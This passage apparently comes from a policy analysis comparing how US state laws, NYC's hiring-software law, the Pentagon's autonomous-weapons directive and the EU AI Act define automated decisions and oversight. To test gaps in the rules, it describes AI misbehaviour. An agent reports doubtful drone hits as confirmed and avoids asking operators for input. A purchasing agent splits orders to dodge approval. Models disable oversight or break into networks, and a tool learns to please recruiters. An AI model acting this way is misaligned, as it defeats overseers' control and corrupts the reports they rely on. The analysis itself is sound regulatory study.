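The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) moved further than Colorado. Its 2023 draft, which Inside Privacy quotes, covered any system that processes personal information and uses computation to make a decision or "facilitate human decisionmaking". Read literally, that includes much ordinary office software. The formal draft of November 2024 narrowed this to technology that "substantially facilitates" human decision-making, meaning that its output is a key factor in a person's decision, such as a score that a reviewer uses as a primary factor. SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, observed that the score only had to be "a" primary factor, so several tools could qualify in the same decision.

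The final definition covers only technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. The regulations define "substantially replaces" as using the output to make a decision without human involvement, though the word "substantially" might suggest that the definition also covers influence. Faegre Drinker (2025), a law firm, quotes the conditions for human involvement: the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, review it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A decision that meets these conditions falls outside the ADMT rules, much as it would fall outside Article 22 under the European reading.

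CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* explains that the agency wanted to focus on a higher-risk use, make compliance simpler and move closer to other jurisdictions. The first reason assumes that a decision becomes much safer once a competent person looks at the output. Supporters of an influence test dispute this assumption, so in making the change the agency in effect sided against them.

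Critics also challenged the agency's legal powers. CalChamber (2025), California's chamber of commerce, argued that the privacy statute allowed rules only on significant decisions without human involvement, and that the draft turned a limited privacy law into broad AI regulation. A comment in the CPPA's public file made this argument more precisely, tracing the phrase "automated decisionmaking" to European privacy law, where it refers to decisions based solely on automated processing, and concluding that California's legislature had adopted that meaning along with the phrase. The argument is serious, although the statute does not define the term. According to Freshfields, state legislators also objected that the agency would exceed its authority by regulating AI in general. Governor Gavin Newsom urged caution to avoid stifling the industry, according to Bloomberg Government's *California’s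 ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*.

The agency also narrowed the list of decisions. It removed insurance, criminal justice and essential goods and services, and specified that advertising does not count. It deleted the definition of artificial intelligence as well, and one commenter worried that without it, companies might claim that their algorithms were AI and therefore exempt. The CPPA replied that ADMT includes AI whenever the technology meets the definition of ADMT. This seems right because the test depends on the technology's role and applies equally to a language model and a simple formula.

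| Rule | Influence needed | Effect of a competent reviewer | Tools outside the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2024 act | AI output assists the decision and could change the outcome | No exemption | Calculators, spell-checkers and similar tools, unless they are a substantial factor |
| Colorado, 2026 act | Output is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome | No automatic exemption | Similar tools, plus those used solely to summarise, organise or draft |
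| California, 2024 draft | Output is a key factor in a human decision, or technology makes the decision | No exemption if the output is a key factor | Listed everyday tools, unless they make or substantially facilitate decisions |
| California, final rules | Technology replaces human decision-making | Takes the decision outside the ADMT rules | Listed everyday tools, unless they replace human decision-making |

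The letting agency's "elevated risk" mark probably falls under both Colorado acts, and under California's 2024 draft if staff treat it as a key factor. It falls outside California's final rules if staff understand the mark, read the rest of the file and can accept the applicant anyway. All 40 lost homes could therefore be outside the ADMT rules, even though the agency uses the same software in the same way.

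Businesses that use ADMT to make significant decisions must comply from 1 January 2027, according to CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). They must notify people before using it, let them opt out and, on request, explain how it reached the result. In some cases a company need not offer an opt-out, for instance if it lets people appeal to a human. The definition could change again. When the board adopted the rules, board member Alastair Mactaggart said that "nothing is written in stone", according to the privacy association IAPP.

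### What happened in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores or ranks candidates for jobs and promotions, if it substantially assists or replaces an employer's discretionary decision. Employers that use a covered tool must commission an independent bias audit, publish a summary and notify candidates. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

The city's rules set a fairly high threshold. They cover a tool if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other sources, including human judgement. Suppose an employer gives a software score 40 per cent of the weight, an interview 40 per cent and experience 20 per cent. The law does not cover the software, because its score does not outweigh the interview. If the score counted for 41 per cent and the interview for 39,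 the law would cover it. The employer chooses these weights, and its managers may not follow them.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. These low numbers do not show how many employers broke the law, because an employer without an audit might not use such software or might have decided that its tool falls below the threshold. If one in 20 of the employers used a covered tool, nearly all of those that did had published audits, but if half used one, about nine in ten had not. The researchers call this situation, in which outsiders can learn almost nothing from the absence of a document, "null compliance".

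A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found that enforcement was also weak. The city department responsible for the law had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The department had received only two complaints about such tools in two years, which is unsurprising if candidates never learn that software scored them.

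The definition is therefore only part of the problem. A more active department would have caught more violations under the same wording, and the study cannot show that a different threshold would have produced more audits. But the wording makes enforcement harder, because the employer holds the facts that determine whether a tool is covered. An employer may know how much weight its managers give a score, but a candidate does not, and an inspector has to investigate to find out, which bears on Schuett's requirement that a definition be practicable. Requiring every employer to list its hiring software, covered or not, would at least show how many audits ought to exist.

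Colorado's lower threshold makes adjusting a score's weight less useful as a way to avoid the law, because a score worth 40 per cent is clearly more than a minimal factor. But companies still classify their own tools. The 2026 act requires "deployers" to keep records and defines them as those who deploy covered technology, so a company that decides its tool is not covered has no duty under the act to record why. If the company is wrong, it may get 60 days to correct the violation before the Attorney General can sue, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. Businesses in California also have to judge for themselves whether their reviewers meet the conditions for human involvement.

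### Influence and misalignment

An influence test suits passive loss of control quite well, because it still applies when people sign off on decisions they have largely handed to software. Colorado's new act makes little use of this advantage, because its notices go to individuals one at a time and it does not require anyone to add them up.

None of the state tests depends on which goals a system pursues. The 2024 Colorado act came closest, defining an AI system as one that infers how to generate outputs "for any explicit or implicit objective". The phrase covered any objective, so it helped to identify AI but did not separate safe goals from dangerous ones. The 2026 act and California's final definition do not mention objectives.

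Two hiring tools could currently produce the same ranking even though one predicts how well people will do the job and the other has learned to favour candidates the recruiter is likely to approve, because its developer rewarded approval in training. Both tools would have the same influence and create the same legal duties, but the second would go wrong whenever the recruiter was prejudiced or could be misled. Colorado requires developers to disclose "known limitations", which helps only if someone has already discovered the problem. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act address dangerous behaviour by the most powerful models, but through duties on their developers.

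As with Article 22, deception can keep a case outside the law. In Colorado, the deployer judges how much influence its own software has, and it will find less influence when the system is better at steering people without their noticing.

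## Machines that choose targets: the Pentagon directive

Colorado's influence test can apply at any step where software affects a decision, but US military policy concentrates on a single step. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), places its strictest requirements on weapons that can choose their own targets and attack them. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" with both these weapons and less independent ones. The department issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Because the directive is internal policy, the department can change it without a vote in Congress.

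### The case for judging weapons by target selection

The remedies in the privacy laws mostly work after the event. Someone who loses a loan because of a software error, for example, can complain and perhaps get the loan later. Nobody can undo a mistaken missile strike, so with weapons the human judgement has to come before the strike.

Target selection is a natural place to draw the line. A missile that steers itself towards a warship an officer has chosen may contain more advanced software than one that searches for ships by itself. But if the first missile's steering fails, it will probably land in the sea, while the second could hit a ferry even if it works perfectly.

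Choosing a target also takes judgement that is hard to program. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to weigh civilian harm against the expected military advantage. A man with a rifle may be a soldier or a shepherd, and a bridge worth destroying one day may be full of refugees the next. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that autonomous weapons would have difficulty making such distinctions because they cannot detect subtle signs of what people intend. It adds that the weapons' opacity would make it hard to hold an operator or developer accountable.

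As in Robodebt, scale makes a flawed rule more harmful. A flawed targeting rule goes into every copy of the weapon, so hundreds of them may attack the same wrong kind of object before anyone notices.

A weapon can choose targets without advanced AI. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) points out that the Israeli Harpy drone could find and attack radar transmitters on its own in the early 1990s. However simple its software, the Harpy would have endangered a radar on a hospital roof. A definition based on what the weapon does covers the Harpy, while one based on machine learning might not.

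The directive's standard of "appropriate" judgement is, for good reason, looser than control over every shot. The crew of a ship under attack from 30 missiles has seconds to respond, and would probably lose the ship if someone had to approve each interception. The captain can exercise judgement earlier, by switching the defensive system on in an empty stretch of sea and off near an airliner's route. According to Just Security, US diplomats explained in 2016 that the standard is deliberately vague because the right level of judgement depends on the circumstances.

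Nobody can say exactly when human judgement falls below the level the directive requires, so the standard does poorly on Schuett's requirement of precision. Officials do not always describe the standard accurately. One told the news site NOTUS, for its article *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator has always been "in the loop". The directive does not contain that phrase, and it permits weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involvement after activation.

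### Three kinds of weapon

Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". Selecting a target means identifying it for attack. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon designed to let operators end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

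A semi-autonomous weapon may still, by itself, find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and home in on the target. "Fire and forget" missiles also count as semi-autonomous, even though nobody may be able to call them back.

| Weapon | Who selects the target | The operator's role after activation | Review by senior officials |
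|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | The weapon | Possibly none | Usually necessary |
| Operator-supervised, a kind of autonomous weapon | The weapon | Can stop an attack | Unnecessary for certain defensive uses |
| Semi-autonomous | An operator | Selects targets, if not already done | Unnecessary |

A weapon can fit both definitions, because the autonomous category depends on what a weapon *can* do and the semi-autonomous one on what people intend it to do. Just Security cites the Altius drones made by Anduril, an American defence company. They can apparently carry out a whole mission alone, but Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator must approve each attack. The drones therefore look autonomous by capability but are semi-autonomous by intended use.

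Whether a weapon needs the senior review depends on its intended use. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt unless it has a mode in which it is meant to work autonomously. This is sensible up to a point, since a function that nobody uses does no harm, and commanders need specific approval to use or modify a weapon in ways that would call for a review. But a software setting could determine whether three of the department's most senior officials have to examine a weapon at all.

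### The scattered tanks

The boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons depends heavily on what counts as a specific target group. The directive's glossary describes this as a discrete group, such as a particular flotilla or formation of enemy tanks. A general class of targets does not qualify, nor does a type, such as one model of tank. A drone is therefore a semi-autonomous weapon when its operator tells it to destroy "those tanks" and an autonomous one when the order is to destroy "any tank of this model."

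Just Security tests this line with the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a formation of tanks. Reconnaissance aircraft spotted the formation 20 minutes earlier, and by the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the swarm may now search the area for them one by one.

One could argue that it may, because the commander chose these tanks and they are still the same tanks after driving behind some trees. The directive allows a semi-autonomous weapon to acquire and identify targets as long as an operator keeps control over selecting them.

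The drones probably cannot tell these tanks from others. Suppose the formation has 12 tanks and the search area also contains four of the same model whose crews have agreed to surrender. Drones that had tracked each of the 12 since launch could pick them out. Drones with only a picture of the model and a boundary on a map would attack all 16, so they would be attacking a type of target, whatever the commander intended. If the four were outside the search area, the same drones with the same instructions would hit exactly the 12 the commander chose.

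The directive's rule for missiles that lock on to a target after launch offers some help. These missiles count as semi-autonomous if they rely on tactics and procedures that maximise the probability that the seeker, when it switches on, finds only the targets an operator selected. For the swarm, this rule would favour a small search area and a short delay. But the directive sets no minimum probability. Officials also classify a weapon before it is developed and again before it is fielded, when nobody knows how far a future tank formation will scatter. Just Security also notes that it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible if the swarm broke the law of war.

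The example therefore shows a weakness in judging a weapon by who selected the target. A human's choice can become outdated while the weapon is still carrying it out, and how quickly that happens depends as much on the battlefield as on the software.

### Review, testing and stopping

An autonomous weapon usually has to pass two senior reviews. Before formal development, it needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before the forces start using it, it needs approval again, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. The reviewers check, among other things, that the design allows for appropriate human judgement, accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and has gone through a legal review.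 A substantial change to the algorithms, the mission or the kinds of target can require new reviews.

The exemptions cover semi-autonomous weapons, as well as operator-supervised systems that attack objects, such as incoming missiles, to defend bases, crewed vehicles or deployed drones. They also cover weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, a category that plausibly includes some jammers. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks, though it accepted that the department was serious about having a process.

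The testing duties also apply to semi-autonomous weapons. Testers must try a weapon in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt, and must analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior". After the software changes, they check that important safety features still work and look for new operating states. Someone must also monitor whether changes in the design or conditions of use make more tests necessary.

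The department's practice may be weaker than its policy. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on 10 military AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The survey suggests that monitoring, one of the directive's better ideas, is not yet routine. It doesn't show that anyone broke the directive, because the sample was small, some projects were at an early stage and not all were weapons.

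Operators need clear procedures for deactivating a weapon's functions. The weapon must also keep its attacks within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or ask the operator for further input. The directive also incorporates the department's AI principles, which include the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour.

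These requirements are much closer to what alignment researchers want than anything in Article 22 or the state laws, which don't require anyone to be able to switch the software off. How well the requirements work depends on the weapon's design. An operator cannot deactivate a drone that has lost its radio link, so the drone has to end the attack itself. A simple timer that shuts down the warhead after 30 minutes will do this even if the targeting software has gone badly wrong. If the targeting software also checks whether the drone is still within its limits, one error can cause both the wrong attack and the failure to stop it.

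### Unintended behaviour as malfunction

The directive is meant to make failures that could lead to unintended engagements less likely and less harmful. An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to attack, including unacceptable collateral damage. A failure is a loss of intended functionality or an inability to perform "as intended or designed". The department aims to keep risk at an acceptable level while still allowing the mission to succeed.

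Both definitions, like the idea of misalignment, depend on whether a system does what people wanted. Suppose a drone learned to recognise enemy trucks from photographs in which the trucks always stood in mud, and now attacks whatever is standing in mud. It resembles the agent that kept going to the coin's old location. This behaviour would count as a failure under the directive, whereas what the drone had learned wouldn't matter under the GDPR. A test on dry ground would probably reveal the failure.

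The directive's list of possible causes, which includes human error, coding errors, jamming, decoys and unexpected situations on the battlefield, shows the limits of this approach. The list is open-ended, but everything on it is either an accident or the work of an enemy, and a system that competently pursues the wrong goal fits neither category.

If the department put an AI agent in charge of a group of drones, and the agent had learned in training to maximise confirmed hits, it might report doubtful hits as confirmed. It might also avoid asking the operator for input, because operators sometimes refuse permission. The directive's definition of failure probably covers this behaviour, since the agent isn't performing as intended, but the safeguards would work less well. The duty to ask for input when an attack exceeds its limits relies on the agent to report this honestly. Realistic testing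 relies on the agent to behave the same way in a test as in combat, and testers think of the adversary as an enemy army rather than the system they are testing.

Treating bad behaviour as malfunction was reasonable for the weapons that existed when the department wrote the directive. Homing missiles don't deceive their operators, so a rule against deception would have added paperwork without making them safer. The approach becomes inadequate if the department uses the kind of general-purpose model that has disabled oversight mechanisms in experiments for planning and target selection.

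### What counts as a weapon

Many military uses of such models fall outside the directive. It does not apply to mines, unguided munitions, unarmed platforms, cyberspace capabilities (even autonomous ones), or systems that are not weapon systems. These exclusions keep a policy about armed force from covering every supply drone and scheduling program, but they also leave out the cases that most resemble the incidents alignment researchers have documented. If the military deployed an agent that broke into computer networks, as OpenAI's agents did, the directive would not apply, however much damage the agent could do.

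Software that helps to plan attacks is harder to classify. The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, has announced Agent Network, a project to develop AI agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. According to Just Security, it is unclear which of the directive's categories would cover agents that propose courses of action to commanders.

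Suppose an agent produces a list of 300 buildings to bomb and an officer approves each one. The agent may not count as a weapon system. The missiles count as semi-autonomous because the officer selected the targets, so they need no senior review. The officer must still be able to exercise appropriate judgement, but the directive's reviewers don't have to examine the software that picked the 300 buildings from thousands of others. Like the recruiter's agent that eliminated 780 applications, this software did most of the selecting before a human looked.

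Claude reportedly helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the US operation against Iran in 2026, according to NOTUS, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many officers can work in parallel, so the figure does not prove that anyone approved targets carelessly. But at that pace, the quality of each approval matters more than which machine fired, and that quality depends partly on automation bias.

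### Steerability and a missing update

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, requires all AI that the military and intelligence agencies adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The requirement is not limited to weapons, so it also covers the cyber agents and planning software that the directive leaves out.

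Steerability means that people can shape a system's "internal behavior" so that it pursues the objectives they give it. Controllability is the ability to "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system and take corrective action" when necessary. These definitions come closer to the concerns of alignment research than the directive does. Steerability connects a system's internal workings with the objectives it pursues, and controllability covers much of what a system would undermine by evading oversight. An agent that hides what it is doing from the people monitoring it is to that extent not controllable.

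The memorandum's definitions set no minimum level of steerability and no method for measuring it. A developer could show that training changes a model's behaviour in the desired direction without showing that the model has adopted the desired goal. However, Trump ordered agencies to prepare standard testing methods within 120 days and to prioritise research on all four properties, so more exact requirements may follow.

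The memorandum also requires that no company be able to disable an AI system that the forces depend on, or to change it substantially without the government's knowledge and approval. A military would want this because a supplier could otherwise switch off its equipment during a war. But it also means that a developer who finds a dangerous flaw in a model cannot simply withdraw it.

Trump ordered the department to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by early September, and to review it every year after that. The department does not appear to have published an update by early December 2026, so the 2023 text remains the best public guide to its policy. Meanwhile, it is expanding its use of drones. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports plans for a new command that would bring together the military's scattered drone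 programmes and begin operating by October 2027.

It is hard to predict whether the update will be stricter. In his January strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", though he may not have used "alignment" in the researchers' sense. He also created a board that can waive requirements not set by statute, which could in principle include parts of the directive. Human Rights Watch wrote that the strategy had apparently removed the requirement of human judgement, but the public text mentions neither that requirement nor the directive. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision at the Pentagon, told NOTUS that he was not especially worried about the update because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons, but he thought Congress should write the central role of human judgement into law.

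### Other places to draw the line

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in February 2026 was partly about which definition should limit the military's use of Claude. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), refused to supply the model for fully autonomous weapons, which he defined as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets". The department wanted contracts that allowed "any lawful use", a limit set by the law rather than by what the weapon does. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, so lawful use would presumably include any that passed its reviews.

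Amodei's category also seems narrower than the Pentagon's. A drone that picks its targets while an operator watches and can stop it is an autonomous weapon under the directive, but it does not take humans out of the loop "entirely". He argued mainly that frontier models are not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and he accepted that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. Like the directive, his argument treats the danger mainly as malfunction. But a model could become very reliable at hitting its targets and still pursue a goal nobody intended.

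Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2013, and Just Security attributes the slow progress partly to disagreement about definitions. Campaigners often call for "meaningful human control", which sounds stricter than "appropriate levels of human judgment" but is about as ambiguous. The EU's AI Act offers no model, because it excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes.

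In 2023 the UN announced that it wanted a legally binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026. In March 2026 Human Rights Watch urged governments meeting in Geneva to strengthen a draft treaty that would ban and regulate autonomous weapons. That July, Just Security called progress towards the UN's goal modest. Anyone drafting such a treaty will have to decide whether a commander who approved an attack on a formation of tanks has also approved an attack on each tank after the formation scatters, and whether the rules should cover the software that suggested the formation as a target.

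## Systems sorted by intended use: the EU AI Act's high-risk rules

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sorts civilian AI systems mainly by the use their makers intend. A system for ranking job applicants is high-risk, so its maker has to manage its risks, document it and design it for human oversight. The maker of a system for ranking holiday photos has almost no duties, even if both systems run on the same model.

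### The case for sorting by use

A phone can unlock itself by comparing its owner's face with a stored image. The police could use much the same program to compare every face at a demonstration with a database of suspects. A false match on the phone is a nuisance, but one at the demonstration can lead to an arrest. A law that regulated face recognition as a technique, regardless of how it was used, would have to be either too strict for phones or too lenient for the police.

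Sorting by use also allows the law to apply early. The provider (the company that develops a system and sells it or puts it into service) has to classify the system before it reaches the market, while the design can still change. Colorado's influence test depends on how a customer's staff treat the output, which nobody knows at that stage. Intended purpose is easier to check because the Act defines it as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation, which an inspector can read.

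The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) call a system's intended purpose "the only relevant determinant" of whether it falls under one of the Act's listed uses. Adding a human reviewer doesn't change that purpose, so a hiring tool stays on the list no matter how many people check its rankings.

Providers write the documents that state a system's intended use, so a company could sell a hiring tool as "talent insights" and say in its terms of service that it is not for hiring. Under the Commission's draft, such a disclaimer is not enough to avoid the high-risk rules if the examples or marketing promote the high-risk use. This addresses careless and cynical labelling, provided that someone reads the marketing, but it doesn't help when the provider honestly describes one use and the system ends up doing something else.

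### What counts as an AI system

The Act's rules for systems apply only to an "AI system", which Article 3(1) defines as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". The system must infer from its input, for "explicit or implicit objectives", how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. It may adapt after deployment but doesn't have to.

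The Act's definition of an AI system includes autonomy, which is also a concern of alignment research. Recital 12 explains autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement", and under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), only systems under full manual control fail this condition. Software that needs a clerk to type in every input still passes if it produces an output that nobody specified exactly. A spam filter therefore meets the autonomy condition, as does an agent that runs a company's servers for a week.

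The guidelines distinguish between explicit and implicit objectives. Developers encode explicit objectives directly, for example as a score to maximise. Implicit objectives can be deduced from a system's behaviour and may arise from its training data. Recital 12 adds that a system's objectives may differ from its intended purpose.

Together these passages come close to describing misalignment. The hiring tool that learned to seek recruiters' approval, for example, has an implicit objective that differs from its intended purpose. In the Commission's own, much milder example, an office assistant's objective is to answer questions accurately and its purpose is to help a department with its work. Neither system's objective changes its risk class, because the definition covers any objective, good or bad.

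The Act's definition of an AI system excludes other software mainly through the word "infers". Recital 12 leaves out systems that run on rules "defined solely by natural persons", and the guidelines give sales dashboards and ordinary spreadsheets as examples. Robodebt's averaging formula would therefore not be an AI system.

The guidelines also exclude a traditional chess program that looks ahead through possible moves and picks the best one. That program is highly goal-directed within its game, but people wrote its rules. The boundary is unclear because the same guidelines list "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that count as AI. They also place some uses of logistic regression outside the definition, even though lenders have long used this method to build credit scores and credit scoring is one of the Act's high-risk uses.

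Lawyers at Linklaters, writing for Conventus Law, complain that the guidelines leave plenty unclear. But they doubt that this matters much in practice, because the Act covers few systems and regulates those heavily ("inch wide; mile deep"). They are probably right, except in cases like credit scoring, since the Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act.

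### From purpose to risk class

Article 6 makes a system high-risk in two situations. The first is when EU law requires an outside body to assess a product, such as a lift, and the system is that product or a safety component of it. The second is when the system's intended purpose appears in Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

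Only the specific uses on the list count. Under essential services, for example, the annex lists public benefits, creditworthiness, life and health insurance, and emergency calls. The letting agency's "elevated risk" mark is probably not covered unless it amounts to a credit assessment, whereas Colorado's law covers housing decisions directly. The Commission can add uses to the annex, but only within the eight areas.

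Autonomy plays a small part when the Commission decides whether to add a new use to the list. Article 7 requires it to consider how autonomously the systems act and whether a human can override them. These factors could lead the Commission to classify a whole category of systems as high-risk, but they don't allow a regulator to reclassify one unusually independent system whose purpose isn't on the list.

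General-purpose products are harder to classify, because the same chatbot can draft a birthday card or assess an asylum claim. The Commission's draft treats a system as high-risk if the provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. This could cover many ordinary assistants, so providers have a strong reason to exclude high-risk uses in everything they publish. Under Article 25, a customer who then changes the intended purpose to a high-risk one takes on the provider's duties.

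### The exemption for minor tasks

Under Article 6(3), a system with a listed use is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by "not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". Colorado's 2026 act uses nearly the same phrase to bring tools under the law, whereas the EU requires the provider to show that its system has no such influence.

The provider does this by showing that the system is intended for one of four kinds of task:

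- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by grade level
- improving the result of work a human has already completed, such as polishing a draft
- detecting departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- preparing for an assessment, for instance by indexing files

The Commission's draft interprets the exemption narrowly. A system that sorts visa documents into fixed folders can be exempt, but not if it labels some of them "less useful". A system that shows a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions can also be exempt, but not if it recommends a result. Human involvement can help to show that a task is minor, though adding a reviewer isn't enough by itself.

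Systems that profile people never qualify for the exemption from high-risk status. The recruiter's agent that eliminated 780 applications used personal data to evaluate people, which is profiling, so a tool sold for that purpose is high-risk even if the recruiter carefully reads the notes on the remaining 20. The AI Act handles this case better than Article 22 of the GDPR, under which someone would first have to notice that the agent made the real decision before the human review.

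Providers decide for themselves whether the exemption applies, but they must document their reasons before the system reaches the market and register it in an EU database. Regulators can ask for those reasons, whereas companies in Colorado need not record theirs. The database also gives EU investigators a list of systems whose makers consider them harmless. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending regulation 2026/1744, shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register.

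### What Article 14 asks of oversight

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, spot anomalies and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure. A separate article requires the companies that use the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

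Article 14 also addresses automation bias by requiring the provider to enable overseers to remain aware that they may rely too much on the output. This awareness may not be enough to overcome the bias.

Oversight measures for a high-risk system must be proportionate to its risks, autonomy and context. Autonomy therefore affects how much oversight the system needs, but not whether it is classified as high-risk.

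These duties come closest to covering oversight evasion. A system that disables its stop button or hides anomalies from its overseer plainly fails Article 14. But the article reads as if the main difficulty were giving a willing overseer a good enough interface. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, can itself teach a system to evade oversight, which is a harder problem.

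Suppose a developer trains a purchasing agent by rewarding it for completed orders, and a manager must approve any order above 1,000 euros and sometimes refuses. During training, the agent happens to split a large order into three small ones that don't need approval. It completes all three and is rewarded, which makes it more likely to split orders in future, although nobody designed it to avoid the manager. The stop button still works, but the manager sees no reason to press it because the small orders don't come up for approval.

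Article 14 requires human oversight only for high-risk systems, and ordinary purchasing isn't on Annex III's list of high-risk uses, so the splitting might not breach it.

### Military use, research and the delay

The Act does not apply to AI systems when they are sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a military drone manufacturer also sells its navigation software to farmers, the Act can still apply to the farm version, though whether that version is high-risk depends on its purpose.

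The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market, but not "testing in real world conditions". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the amended law, defines this as a temporary test of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, to gather reliable data. OpenAI's agents reached real computers at Hugging Face during training and evaluations, but this was hardly a planned test of their intended purpose. The high-risk rules therefore probably would not have covered the incident, even if the agents had been meant for a listed use.

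The research exclusion makes sense for most products. An unfinished lift is dangerous mainly to people in the workshop, and inspecting every prototype would slow down research. But a model with a network connection can harm outsiders before its developer has decided what use to sell it for, which is a problem for any rule that only starts to apply when a product enters the market.

None of the high-risk duties apply yet. The amending regulation postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The regulation cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities and assessment procedures. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Commission had wanted the timing to depend on when the standards were ready, but Parliament and national governments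 insisted on fixed dates.

Types of system lawfully on the market before the new dates can stay there without the new duties as long as their design doesn't change significantly. Agents may not benefit for long, because developers keep replacing the models they run on. Because of the delay, there are also no enforcement cases to learn from. The Commission's classification guidelines were still a draft when consultation on them closed in July 2026, and only the Court of Justice can settle how to interpret the Act.

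### Steps that no stated purpose lists

The Act does not define "agent". The European Commission says in its answer to *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that the Act's definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models are "sufficient to cover AI agents", though it calls its views on agents "only preliminary".

An agent can still end up performing a listed use. Suppose a company sells an office agent for scheduling and correspondence, and all its documents clearly exclude personnel decisions. A manager asks the agent to reduce overtime costs in the support team. The agent reads the support tickets, scores each employee's speed and gives the slowest people fewer shifts. Annex III includes systems intended to allocate tasks based on individual behaviour, so a tool sold for this purpose would be high-risk. But the provider excluded that use, and the manager asked only for lower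 costs, leaving the agent to choose the method.

It is unclear who would be responsible under the high-risk rules. The manager did not deliberately give the agent a new purpose, so Article 25 is hard to apply. A regulator could argue that the use was foreseeable, but the Commission's draft relies on foreseeability mainly where the provider has failed to exclude high-risk uses consistently. Nobody intended the high-risk use at first, but the company has arguably adopted it as a new purpose if the manager sees the rota, understands how the agent produced it and keeps using the agent this way.

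Under the draft, a provider cannot avoid the high-risk rules by splitting a hiring system into ten modules that are each too minor to qualify. The Commission assesses linked systems, expressly including agentic ones, as a whole. But the linked actions must still serve "an intended high-risk purpose", so this approach covers a provider who hides such a purpose but not the office agent's provider, who never had one.

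Some of the Act's prohibitions depend less on intention. Article 5 bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's decisions, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The ban applies regardless of the system's risk class, and the Commission considers it particularly relevant to agents. This ban is the closest these rules come to addressing deception in the alignment sense. An agent that lies to an evaluator about a test result would be covered only if the lie materially distorted someone's decision and caused, or was likely to cause, significant harm.

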